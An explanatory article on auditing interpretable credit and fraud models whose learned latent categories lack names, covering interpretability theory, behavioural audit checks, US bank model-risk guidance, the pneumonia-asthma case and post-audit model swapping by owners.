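# Auditing and managing interpretable models whose learned categories have no names

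## How can a model be interpretable if no one can say what its categories mean?

A predictive model uses measurements of a case, called inputs, to estimate something not yet known about it, called the outcome. Lenders use such models to estimate whether a borrower will default, and card companies use them to flag payments that are probably fraudulent. Many modern models put the inputs through millions of multiplications that no person could retrace. Others end in a calculation as short as a weighted sum of a few terms. People in the field usually call these models interpretable because a person can follow the computation step by step.

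The terms of the sum can be harder to interpret. Often an earlier stage, the encoder, condenses the inputs into a handful of new numbers, and the readable part of the model works on those. Training selects these numbers because they summarise the data well or help to predict the outcome, not for their meaning. Each one is a learned category, also called a latent feature, which is a quantity or grouping that a model formed during training and uses to predict. Some learned categories match a word that people already have. Many do not, or nobody has checked. A category stays unnamed until someone has described it and tested that description against how the category behaves.

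Suppose, as a small invented case, that a lender estimates the risk of default with this formula:

log-odds of default = −2 + 0.8·z1 − 0.6·z2

Log-odds express a probability in a form suited to addition. If p is the probability of default, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and negative values mean less than that. Suppose the encoder gives one applicant the values z1 = 1.5 and z2 = −0.5. The applicant's log-odds of default are then −2 + 1.2 + 0.3 = −0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.5), or about 38%. Anyone with a calculator can reproduce that figure, even though no one at the lender can say what z1 or z2 is.

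### Following a computation and knowing what it is about

Whether the lender's model counts as interpretable depends on which of two things the word means. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers called their methods interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished three properties of models whose workings can be inspected. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, carry out every calculation that leads to the prediction. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The third property, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, for instance whether one can prove that it always arrives at a single solution, and matters less here.

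Simulatability depends mostly on a model's size. Lipton notes that a linear model with enough terms, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network, so a model's type alone doesn't make it interpretable. The lender's formula, as written, is small enough to simulate easily. But if the encoder behind it is a neural network, the steps from the applicant's file to z1 and z2 may be very hard to follow. A person could follow an encoder that is a weighted sum, but may still have no name for the result.

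The formula fails the test of decomposability. Lipton's example of a decomposable part is a decision tree node that corresponds to a plain description, such as all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. He adds that this property requires the inputs to be individually interpretable, "disqualifying some models with highly engineered or anonymous features". The lender's z1 is such an anonymous feature. One can describe the parameter 0.8 as the strength of association between z1 and default, but no one can say what z1 means.

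Lipton doesn't treat decomposability as a gold standard, because a feature's weight can depend on which other features the model includes. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. A reader who knows what "vaccinated" means can still misread its weight, so a name is necessary for this kind of understanding but not sufficient.

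Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) have since drawn the same division formally. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, they propose four conditions that a model should meet to be interpretable for a given person, and two of them correspond roughly to the two senses. One of these, inference equivariance, is about prediction. It assumes that the person has some way of translating the model's terms into their own. The person can then either translate the inputs and reason with their own mental model, or run the real model and translate its output. If both routes always give the same answer, the person can predict the model. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that this ability is essential but not enough, in part because many translations are possible and some of them do not preserve meaning.

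To fix this, they add a condition called concept-closure invariance. They define a concept as a set of descriptions paired with a set of objects. The objects are all those that fit every description, and the descriptions are all those the objects share. A translation is sound if the translated descriptions still pick out the same objects, as when "black" becomes "noir".

The lender's formula shows why the second condition does separate work. Let an analyst decide to call z1 "recklessness" and z2 "thrift". The analyst can now predict every score without error, using a tidy story in which reckless people default more and thrifty people less. Prediction would go just as well with any other pair of words. Nothing in the arithmetic tests whether the applicants with high z1 are reckless. (Barbiero and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis that their four conditions suffice, and they wrote a position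 paper rather than an experiment. The point about translations doesn't depend on the rest of the framework.)

### Taking the names away

The analyst's story is easy to criticise because its words were plainly made up. A more uncomfortable argument concerns models whose variable names nobody thinks to question. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (Wentworth, 2022) starts from a diagram of the kind made familiar by Judea Pearl, a pioneer of causal modelling. In the diagram, the season affects how much it rains and how often people run the sprinkler, rain or the sprinkler makes the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The diagram supports many calculations about causes, and each agrees with common sense, so it looks like a clear example of an interpretable model.

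Wentworth then replaces every label with a random string. The arrows and probabilities stay the same, and any program that ran on the old diagram gives the same results on the new one. The diagram now looks much less interpretable because it has lost the words that made it readable, though the computation never used them. He adds that the same code could describe an entirely different subject, such as a person's sleep, with the season affecting room temperature and exercise, those two affecting sleep, and sleep affecting the next day's productivity.

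Wentworth acknowledges that it may seem unfair to fault a causal diagram for not attaching labels to real things, since that is not the problem it solves. But he says that interpretability is about attaching a model's internal quantities to things outside it. Researchers count it a success when they find a neuron that responds reliably to trees and to nothing else. The equivalent task for a causal model would be to remove the labels and work out from scratch what each node stands for. On his account, people are no better at that than they are with neural networks, and a node that someone has labelled "tree" needs as much checking as a neuron does.

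This seems right about names that nobody has checked, but it is less convincing when a name is based on a measurement. According to a technical report by the credit-scoring company FICO, which Lipton cites, FICO trains credit models by logistic regression, the same form as the lender's formula, on variables such as the average age of a person's accounts, their debt ratio and their number of late payments. If those column headings were scrambled, a clerk could quickly restore them by looking up where each column comes from. The name "late payments" summarises a procedure that people know how to carry out and dispute. z1 also has a procedure, the encoder's calculation, which people can inspect exactly, but it doesn't lead back to a name because z1 never had one.

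A reader of Wentworth's essay raised a different objection, that the number of unlabelled parts matters. Suppose one method solves a problem with M unlabelled parts and another needs a far larger number, N. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the reader argued, it is obviously correct to call the first method more interpretable, and Wentworth's title is wrong. If M is a trillion and N a quadrillion, the first may still be more interpretable in some literal sense, but the difference hardly matters because nobody will make sense of either. The reader would have preferred a title along the lines that logical and probabilistic systems can be giant inscrutable messes too. Another commenter doubted that the small-M case is common, arguing that a model gets by with far fewer parameters only when people already understand the process well, as in a physics experiment, or when the data are so noisy that a simple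 model extracts all the information in them.

The reply is compatible with Wentworth's argument that names have to come from somewhere other than the mathematics, because it concerns how much work it takes to supply them. For the models at issue here the reply is encouraging, since two categories, or even thirty, are few enough to investigate one at a time. However, the count of visible parts leaves out the encoder. The lender's formula has three parameters, but z1 may depend on thousands more, and anyone who wants to know what z1 responds to has to read those parameters or experiment on them.

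Concern about programs borrowing meaning from the names people give them predates today's methods. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) made fun of habits that he thought were hurting his field's credibility, and admitted to sharing them. One was the "wishful mnemonic", the practice of giving parts of a program names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. Paine (2009), in a *Dr. Dobb's* post that shares the paper's title, explains that such names describe what the programmer would like the code to do, not what it does. In a passage reprinted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), McDermott says that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is begging the question and will mislead many people, himself most of all. He says the researcher should instead call the loop G0034 and see whether he can still convince anyone that it performs some part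 of understanding.

G0034 is what Lisp programmers call a gensym, a meaningless symbol that the computer generates on request. McDermott recommended using gensyms to test one's own work. A program might store the claim that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). Replacing STATE-OF-MIND with a gensym gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which he thought looked much more dubious. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Truly Part Of You*, replaced every word, leaving G1071(G1072, G1073), and a reader can't tell from this whether the program was about happiness or hamburgers. "If you delete the suggestive English names, they don't grow back," he wrote. Wentworth's essay links to Yudkowsky's and also describes labels as suggestively named Lisp tokens, so it's fairly clear that he drew on it.

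Mitchell thinks the habit has survived and now extends to the tests researchers use to judge their systems. A benchmark with "language understanding" in its title measures a very limited version of that skill, and some programs score well on it through statistical shortcuts. Because of the name, newspapers then report accurate scores as evidence that machines have overtaken people at understanding language.

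The lender has the opposite problem from the one McDermott criticized. His programmers used grand words with very little substance, whereas the lender has no word for z1, which accounts for most of the distance between a typical applicant and the one at 38%. In a sense, the lender has already followed the first half of McDermott's advice, because z1 is as bare a symbol as G0034 and nobody will mistake it for insight. Wentworth considers this somewhat fortunate, since a blank label at least accurately represents how much people know. The lender has yet to follow the second half of the advice, which is to find out what z1 does and only then name it.

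### How training produces categories without names

Several common methods produce such quantities, and each leaves them unnamed for much the same reason.

Principal component analysis is one of the oldest such methods. Its first component is the weighted sum of the inputs that varies most from case to case, with the overall size of the weights fixed so that larger weights can't inflate the variance. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components. A component generally mixes all the inputs. For a borrower, it might be 0.5 times income, plus 0.4 times account age, minus 0.3 times the number of cards, plus a dozen smaller terms. An analyst may look at the large weights and think of "affluence", but the weights were set only to maximize variance under these constraints.

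Matrix factorisation starts from a table with most cells empty, such as a table of customers and the products they bought. It gives each customer and each product a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying a customer's list by a product's list term by term and adding the results comes close to the value in the matching cell, where that value is known. Each position in the lists is a learned category. Clustering puts cases into groups so that each case lies near the average of its group, and it labels each case with a group number, such as 4.

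An embedding is the list of numbers, often hundreds, that an encoder produces for one person, item or text. The encoder is usually a neural network that has learned some task, such as filling in a missing word, and the numbers are whatever internal quantities helped it do that task. A sparse autoencoder converts the internal activity of an existing network into a much larger set of categories. The original activity must be recoverable from these categories, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope this sparsity will make each category correspond to one thing a person would recognise, but they still have to examine each one to find out.

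Each method optimizes a target, whether variation captured, cells reproduced, distance to a group average or accuracy on a task, and none of these targets measures whether people have a word for the result. The target also usually leaves some details open. Reversing a component, so that every high value becomes low, doesn't change how well it meets the target, and with several of these methods retraining can rotate the whole set of components into new mixtures.

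### A fraud model that anyone can read

The card-fraud dataset *creditcard* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015), available on the public repository OpenML, is a real example of this. It came from a collaboration between the payments company Worldline and the Université Libre de Bruxelles, and covers two days of payments by European cardholders in September 2013. Of its 284,807 transactions, 492, or about 0.17%, were fraudulent. Apart from the outcome, each row has thirty numbers. Two are the payment amount and the seconds elapsed since the first transaction in the file. The other twenty-eight, V1 to V28, are principal components of the original inputs, which the uploaders withheld for confidentiality.

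Anybody can download the file and fit a logistic regression to it. The result will be a one-line formula like the lender's, but longer. If the coefficient on V14 were −0.9 (an invented figure), each additional unit of V14 would multiply the odds of fraud by about 0.41, all else equal. That is precise, but a fraud investigator can't use it to decide which shops to watch or what pattern of spending should raise suspicion. Only the coefficients on amount and time could be usefully discussed with someone who knows the business.

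The gap is more striking in simpler models. OpenML lists scores for several, including a decision stump, which compares a single column with a single threshold and is about as easy to follow as a predictive model can be. The stump has an AUC of 0.84, meaning that in 84% of random pairings of a fraudulent with an honest payment it ranks the fraudulent one as more suspicious, with ties counted as half. Its error rate works out at 386 misclassified transactions, compared with 492 for a rule that calls every payment honest and 152 for an ordinary decision tree on the same page. If the stump's column is one of the twenty-eight, as seems likely, the whole model is "suspect fraud when this V is beyond that value". Anyone could apply that rule, but even the person who built it would learn nothing about fraud from it.

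It would be unfair to blame the file for this, because names hardly matter for calibrating probabilities when one class is very rare, which is the subject of the paper Dal Pozzolo and colleagues ask its users to cite. Those users also know less about the file's variables than most organisations know about their own. Worldline could presumably write V14 as a weighted sum of known inputs, but an outsider has neither a name for it nor the formula. An auditor will want to find out early which of these is missing, because the holder of a formula can share it, whereas if a category was never named, there is no name to share.

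### What an auditor can read in the lender's formula

In an audit, people who did not build a model check in a structured way whether it works, is lawful and is fit for its use. An auditor of the lender's model might have only its one line and the values of z1 and z2 for every applicant.

An auditor can learn a fair amount from the model without names for its categories. An applicant at zero on both categories has log-odds of −2, a default probability of about 12%. Each extra unit of z1 multiplies the odds by e^0.8, or 2.2, and each extra unit of z2 multiplies them by e^−0.6, or 0.55. Three units of z1 offset exactly four of z2. On the log-odds scale, the effect of z1 doesn't depend on z2, and there are no thresholds at which the score jumps. For the applicant at 38%, z1 contributed 1.2 to the log-odds and z2 contributed 0.3, so four-fifths of the rise above the baseline is due to z1. If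 the lender refuses anyone above 30%, the auditor can also calculate how close the case was, with an exactness few neural networks allow. With z2 unchanged, z1 would have had to be about 1.07 instead of 1.5.

Parts of the model are harder to interpret than they look. The coefficient on z1 (0.8) is larger than the one on z2 (0.6), but which category matters more also depends on how widely each varies among applicants. If z1 typically varies by one unit and z2 by three, z2 does more to separate one applicant from another. The same problem arises in the fraud file, where the standard deviation is about 2 for V1 and only 0.33 for the narrowest component. The plus sign on z1's coefficient also conveys little, because if the encoder had produced z1 with its sign reversed, the coefficient would be −0.8 and every prediction would be the same. In a FICO-style model, the sign on late payments means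 that people who have paid late are more likely to default, and a loan officer can agree or object. Nobody can assess the sign on z1 this way without knowing which applicants score high on it.

Auditors lose the most when categories have no names, because much of their ordinary checking consists of noticing that a weight has an odd sign or size. Lipton retells a case from Caruana and colleagues in which a model of pneumonia deaths gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because they got more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care might have withheld the treatment that kept them alive. A doctor who sees a negative weight next to the word "asthma" can object immediately, but would have no reason to question the same weight next to a category labeled only z7.

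Because z1 has no name, the auditor also can't tell from the formula whether 1.5 is the correct value for this applicant, since there is no payslip or bank statement to compare it with. Re-running the encoder only shows that the same input gives the same output, so it won't catch an error in the applicant's file. The auditor also can't tell whether z1 draws on something the lender has no right to use, because the formula would be identical whether z1 tracked missed payments or the neighbourhood where the applicant grew up.

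A lender that keeps such a model in service for years has to monitor, change and justify it as well as read it. If the average of z1 among new applicants goes from 0 to 0.5 over a winter, the predicted odds for an applicant at the average rise by about half, and the lender has to find out whether riskier people are applying or a data feed has broken. When a rule forbids some kind of information, or part of the formula is doing harm, staff need to know which coefficient to change and what else that will affect. The lender also has to justify the model to its board, to a supervisor or a court, and to the applicant at 38%, who may well ask what counted against them. Using the formula, the lender can accurately answer that their z1 was 1.5.

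## What can an auditor check without knowing what the categories mean?

An auditor who can't read z1 can still test the model that uses it. The auditor gives the model cases, records its scores and compares them with what the borrowers went on to do. These behavioural checks test what the model does, so they work the same way whether or not its categories have names. Some need only a table of scores and outcomes. For others, the auditor must be able to run the encoder on altered applications, which a lender may be reluctant to allow.

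### Comparing scores with outcomes

The simplest check is to test the model on loans made after the training period. If the developers trained on loans made up to 2023, the auditor can score loans made in 2024, wait to see who defaults, and calculate the AUC, the ranking measure that OpenML lists for the fraud models. Banks call this back-testing. For fifteen years US examiners worked from the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). In it, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, warned that testing on a sample held back from the development data is no substitute for back-testing. Such a sample usually comes from the same years as the training data, so a model that relies on conditions peculiar to those years will pass.

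Back-testing is slow because a five-year loan can take five years to go bad. The agencies advised banks to watch early-warning measures in the meantime, and a missed first payment would be an obvious one. A lender also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the test covers only accepted applicants. A falling AUC doesn't show which part of the model is at fault.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the model halved everyone's predicted risk, the AUC would stay the same and the lender would lose a lot of money. To catch this, the auditor checks calibration, or whether the predicted probabilities match the observed rates. Of 1,000 borrowers with a predicted risk of 12%, about 120 should default. Suppose exactly 120 do, but 80 of them come from the 500 younger borrowers and 40 from the 500 older ones. The model looks well calibrated overall, but it understates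 the risk of the younger borrowers (16%) and overstates that of the older ones (8%), so auditors also check calibration within subgroups.

They have to think of the subgroups first, and small ones give unclear answers. Among 50 borrowers at 12% the expected number of defaults is six, but anything from two to ten would be unremarkable. The auditor can, however, also sort borrowers by z1 itself. If the tenth with the highest z1 default at 20% where the model predicts 30%, the weight of 0.8 is probably too steep at that end. The auditor would have found a real fault in the formula with no idea of what z1 measures. (Whether a model treats people of different race or sex fairly is a harder matter than calibration.)

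An auditor can check whether the unnamed categories are worth having by comparing the lender's model with a simpler one. The auditor fits a logistic regression to inputs with plain names, such as late payments, debt ratio and age of accounts, and tests both models on the same later loans. If the lender's model has an AUC of 0.80 and the simpler one 0.79, using z1 and z2 improves prediction very little. It is also worth having a loan officer read the files of the applicants on whom the two models disagree most.

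Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it seems, because two models trained on the same records tend to reproduce the faults in those records. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that a close match with a benchmark can give a bank a "false degree of comfort". They also pointed out that a benchmark is only another prediction, so a difference doesn't prove the model wrong.

### Switching off a category or changing an input

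In an ablation, the auditor switches off one category, usually by setting it to its average for everyone, and measures how the predictions change. The applicant in the lender's example has z1 = 1.5, z2 = −0.5 and a 38% risk of default. If both categories average zero, switching off z1 changes the log-odds to −2 + 0.3 = −1.7 and lowers the risk to 15%. Switching off z2 instead changes the log-odds to −2 + 1.2 = −0.8 and lowers the risk only to 31%. By doing this for the whole portfolio, the auditor can measure how much each category contributes to accuracy and find the borrowers whose scores depend on it most.

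With a formula this short, the auditor could work out the effect on any one applicant from the weights, but not the loss of accuracy, which is also easy to misinterpret. If z1 and z2 overlap, and the auditor refits the formula after removing z1, the weight on z2 will grow to compensate and z1 will look unnecessary. Without refitting, the auditor may be scoring combinations that never occur among real applicants. Either way, the result shows only how much the model relies on z1, not whether it should.

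The auditor can also change a single entry in the application itself, run the encoder and the formula again, and compare the scores. Suppose that adding one missed payment raises z1 by 0.5 and leaves z2 unchanged. The log-odds rise by 0.4, and the applicant's predicted risk of default goes from 38% to about 48%. This check is especially useful when the categories have no names, because the auditor can state how a missed payment affects the predicted risk without mentioning z1.

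The Federal Reserve and OCC recommended a similar check, called sensitivity analysis, in 2011. They advised banks to make small changes to inputs and parameters and confirm that the outputs moved within "an expected range", and to vary several inputs together to find interactions. A loan officer expects a missed payment to raise the predicted risk and would be alarmed if it lowered it. Nobody has such expectations about z1, so an auditor who changes z1 directly can measure the effect exactly but has no expected result to compare it with.

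Testing the encoder by changing its inputs also has practical limits. If the encoder is a neural network, the effect of a missed payment may differ from one applicant to the next, so a few trials aren't enough to establish it. Some changes describe applicants who couldn't exist, such as someone with five more credit cards and the same total credit limit. If the encoder reads free text, there may be no single entry to change.

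### Distilling the model into one that people can read

An auditor who isn't allowed to run the model can still use the method from *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018). It needs only a table listing, for each person, some inputs, the model's score and what happened afterwards.

The auditor trains two new models on that table. The mimic model learns to reproduce the scores, and the outcome model learns to predict what happened. Both have the same readable form, a sum of curves with one curve for each input, plus some terms for pairs of inputs. The auditor can therefore subtract the outcome model's curve for age from the mimic's. Where the mimic's curve is higher, the audited model assigns more risk at that age than the outcomes support. Tan and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for these differences, so that an auditor would not mistake noise for a real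 difference.

They first tried the method on models whose workings they partly knew. One was a published formula for estimating the chance that a person stopped by New York police had a weapon. It added 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 scored records with 40 inputs, the mimic recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other input a weight of zero. Another was a score for involvement in shootings, which the Chicago police had released along with 16 inputs. The police said that the score used only eight of them, and the mimic gave weight to those eight and none to the others.

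Results on COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, were harder to interpret. The mimic and the outcome model agreed closely on the effect of prior offences. They disagreed about defendants aged 18 and 19, whom the mimic rated as low-risk although, judging by the outcomes, risk was highest at about that age. They also differed on race and sex. Tan and colleagues offered several possible explanations, including that only 3% of the sample was between 18 and 20, and that COMPAS might be too simple in form to capture how youth interacts with other factors. They said they couldn't tell which was right without more tests.

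They also devised a test for whether COMPAS used information missing from their table. If the scoring model relied on a missing input that also helps predict the outcome, both new models should tend to make errors on the same people, so their errors should be correlated. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores they audited. On a scale of one to ten, every mimic of COMPAS they tried was off by about two points or more on average, even random forests, which are far more flexible. Adding 3,000 people reduced the typical error only from 2.0 to 1.98.

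The lender's auditor could use the same method to get curves that show how the score varies with late payments, debt and so on. They could also apply it to z1 alone to find which named inputs reproduce it, which seems an easy and sensible first step towards naming it. But distillation describes a model in terms of its inputs, so the inputs need meaningful names. In the card-fraud file from OpenML, 28 of the 30 inputs are anonymous components, labelled V1 to V28. Distillation would return curves for these components, but the curves wouldn't tell an investigator what the components mean.

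A mimic that reproduces 95% of the variation in a score may miss the rest because of random noise, or because the model scores a small group of people oddly. The auditor has to examine those people separately. But the method doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what to look for, which Tan and colleagues consider its main advantage over audits that test one or two chosen traits.

### What US bank supervisors ask for

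American bank supervisors recently gave these checks a larger formal role. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, published as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Both documents cover how banks should assess a model's "conceptual soundness", but they describe the task differently.

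In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted validators to review the evidence for "the methods used and variables selected". Developers were to document the theory behind a model, generally with support from published research and industry practice, and validators were to compare that theory with alternatives. A bank whose model relied on z1 would have struggled to justify selecting that variable, because it could have said only that training had produced it and that it predicted well.

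The 2026 text still covers design choices, assumptions and data selection. But the agencies now say that evaluating theoretical construction "may be important for some models", while for others "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. This accommodates models like the lender's, which have no theory to evaluate.

It's less clear how much an auditor would learn from the substitutes. The agencies don't define an interpretability measure, and the lender could present its one-line formula as proof of interpretability even though nobody there knows what z1 is. The 2011 guidance treated benchmarking mainly as part of monitoring and placed it next to the warning about false comfort. The current guidance puts benchmarking under conceptual soundness and omits the warning. A bank could therefore cite its model's agreement with another model trained on the same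 flawed records as evidence that the design is sound.

The guidance is also not binding. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank for not complying with it, though they may still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor model management. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin of the same date.

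The agencies exclude simple arithmetic from their definition of a model. The lender's system is almost certainly still within scope because, although its last step is a sum, statistics produced its weights and categories. The agencies also exclude generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself, but they cover other kinds of AI. It is unclear from the text whether they cover a scorecard whose encoder comes from a generative language model, an increasingly common way to build one.

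On 4 November 2026 the OCC addressed the excluded systems in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners whose title uses the US government's new term for AI. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* stresses that the framework creates no new requirements. Examiners are to consider explainability, among other factors. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes this as whether someone can trace an output to a rationale that satisfies legal duties, such as telling applicants why they were refused. The same article notes that the existing guidance still governs models that are not generative, so the April text applies to a conventional credit model with unnamed categories.

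### The asthma patients

The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk shows that a model can pass nearly all of these checks and still be dangerous. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. But they had found the asthma pattern using another method, which produced readable rules.

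The rule was true of the data because hospitals often sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, but it was backwards as a guide to admission. The team reasoned that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody could see, so they chose logistic regression even though it was less accurate.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using the records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. Their model was a sum of readable curves, the same type that Tan's group later used for audits, and it was about as accurate as the best opaque methods. The asthma effect appeared again, this time as a visible term that doctors could question. A history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk in a similar way.

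If the term had been called "factor 7", a doctor would have had no more reason to question its negative weight than that of the nameless z7.

The statistical checks would not have helped either. If 5% of asthmatics died under intensive care and 20% would have died at home (invented figures), the model would predict 5%. Patients held back for testing went to the same hospitals and received the same care, so about 5% of their asthmatics died too, and the model would be well calibrated for them. Patients from the following year would give the same result, as long as doctors kept treating asthma the same way. A rival model trained on the same records would make the same prediction. Ablating factor 7 would make the model predict too many deaths among asthmatics and reduce its accuracy, so an auditor would conclude that factor 7 was one of its more valuable parts. The error would show up only after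 the hospital had acted on the scores and patients sent home had begun to die.

These tests fail because they measure how well the model predicts deaths under the care that patients actually got, whereas the hospital wanted to know who would die without that care. An auditor can't tell the two apart from the table of scores and outcomes. The people who caught the error knew from outside the data that asthma is bad for someone with pneumonia, and they could apply that fact only because the term had a name.

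Two of the name-free checks might still have caught it. If asthma was an entry in the patient's record, an auditor who switched it from "no" to "yes" would have seen the predicted risk fall. A distilled model with a curve for asthma would have shown the same effect. Both checks depend on named inputs, and both get weaker as the encoder mixes more inputs into each category. If factor 7 combined asthma with steroid prescriptions, wheezing and earlier admissions, each would have a small effect, and an auditor could easily overlook a small effect in the wrong direction. An encoder that reads doctors' notes might have no asthma entry to switch.

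An auditor could also check whether treatment explains a category's good outcomes. If patients with a high factor 7 went to intensive care five times as often as others, treatment may be why they did well, and the hospital shouldn't use that category to decide who gets treatment until someone has investigated. The auditor can do this without a name for factor 7, but needs treatment records and must already suspect that treatment is distorting the outcomes. The people who found the asthma error weren't looking for it, which is partly why it is famous.

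### Are names and visible weights enough?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of a conclusion one could draw from this story, that a model with named inputs and visible weights is safe in the hands of attentive people. The paper reports a series of experiments with preregistered hypotheses and 3,800 participants in total.

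In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw a "clear" model that showed its inputs and their weights, while others saw the same model as a black box. The model used either two inputs, such as floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight. The researchers matched the models so that everyone got the same predictions for the same apartments. For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

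As expected, people who saw the clear model with two inputs were best at guessing its predictions, which Lipton calls simulating the model. But they did not follow its advice more closely than the others did. The model badly overpriced apartments with odd combinations of features, such as one bedroom and three bathrooms. More surprisingly, people who could see the weights corrected these mistakes less than people who couldn't. The researchers thought the extra information had distracted participants from the apartment itself. Consistent with this, the gap shrank in a later experiment when they drew people's attention to the unusual features.

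The doctors and the apartment shoppers faced different kinds of mistake. The asthma error was in a weight, and a reader with medical knowledge could see that it was wrong for every patient it applied to. In the apartment model, the weight on bathrooms was reasonable for ordinary homes, but the strange apartment should have raised suspicion. Studying the weights could hardly reveal that the apartment was unusual, and it seems to have taken up attention that might have helped the shoppers notice.

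The participants were also members of the public doing a short paid task, and nobody had asked them to audit anything. A specialist with a week and a checklist would probably do better, though the experiments don't test this. The experiments do undermine the assumption that showing people a readable model is a check in itself. A lender that named z1 and z2 and showed every loan officer the formula would still need to test whether the officers caught more errors as a result, since they might catch fewer.

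### When the owner can change the model after the audit

So far, we have assumed that the model's owner is honest. A dishonest owner could show the auditor a well-behaved model and switch to another one afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies how well an auditor can guard against this by querying the model and recording its decisions.

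In their setting, the owner declares what type of model it uses, such as a decision tree, and the auditor then submits a set of cases. After the audit, the owner may replace the model with any other of the declared type that gives the same answers on those cases, since the auditor could ask about them again. The auditor wants to estimate a property of the model. The researchers chose demographic parity, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, and asked how much the owner could change this difference after the audit without the auditor noticing.

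If the model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of decisions, the owner can greatly change the gap between two groups without changing any decision the auditor has tested. Suppose the auditor tests 10% of each group and finds that the two groups do equally well. The owner can then accept everyone else in one group and refuse everyone else in the other, which produces a gap of 90 percentage points in either direction. The possible span is therefore 180 points out of a maximum of 200. Written as a proportion, the span is 2 − (a + b), where a and b are the fractions of each group that the auditor tested. It depends only on these fractions, however the auditor chose the cases. Godinot and colleagues concluded that for such models no way of choosing questions can beat random sampling. The same holds when the auditor doesn't know what type of model the owner uses, since the auditor then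 can't rule out any pattern of decisions.

Simple models leave less room for manipulation. The researchers tested linear models, small neural networks called perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees on three datasets, in 500 configurations. On the two larger datasets, linear models and perceptrons were hard to manipulate in every configuration. On the smallest, with 395 students, even these could fit the data closely enough to allow manipulation. The configurations that predicted best mostly left little room for manipulation, so an honest owner's model is usually easy to audit. But an owner who wanted to cheat could choose a more flexible configuration, which in most cases reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

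On this account, the lender's formula should be very easy to audit. An auditor can work out its three parameters from the exact scores and the z1 and z2 values of three suitably different applicants. Any later change to the formula would alter at least one of those applicants' scores. The formula's readable structure therefore protects the auditor even though the categories have no names.

This protection does not cover the encoder. A lender could leave −2, 0.8 and −0.6 unchanged and retrain the network that produces z1, and the system as a whole would be as flexible as that network. An auditor who had checked only the formula would miss the change. Godinot and colleagues argue that regulators need more than the ability to query a model, and they suggest requiring owners to supply certificates that an outsider can verify with little effort. In the lender's case, a modest version would be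 for the auditor to record a cryptographic fingerprint of the encoder file, a short code that changes if any part of the file does, and to check from time to time that the system in use still matches it. A match would prove that the encoder is the same one the auditor tested, but z1 may still behave differently if the applicants, or the data feeds that describe them, have changed.

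## How can one tell that an unnamed category has changed?

A lender's staff could probably suggest a cause within a day if their applicants' average income fell sharply over a winter, but not if the average of an unnamed category such as z1 rose from 0 to 0.5. They could still work out what kind of change had occurred, because each of the three main kinds leaves a different trace in the data.

### Three kinds of change

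The lender may be getting different applicants. If it opens branches in a region with many layoffs, more people with a high z1 may apply, although an applicant with a z1 of 1.5 is no riskier than before. The formula still gives correct probabilities, but more of them are high.

The link between the category and the outcome may change instead. The same sorts of people apply, but those with a high z1 now default more often, perhaps because interest rates have gone up, so the weight of 0.8 is now too low. Researchers often call a change in the inputs "virtual" drift and a change in this link "real" drift, and *What Changed?* (2026) treats these terms as standard.

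The encoder can also change, so that the same number stands for something else. The lender will know if its own staff retrained the encoder, but a supplier may not announce an update. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that an organisation buying a language model as a service relies on the model's name, while the provider can change how it delivers the model or substitute another under the same name. An earlier audit result then describes a model that is no longer in use, and nothing in the result shows this. Suppose an update reverses the sign of z1. The applicant who had 1.5 now gets −1.5, and the predicted risk drops from 38% to 5%, though the applicant has not changed.

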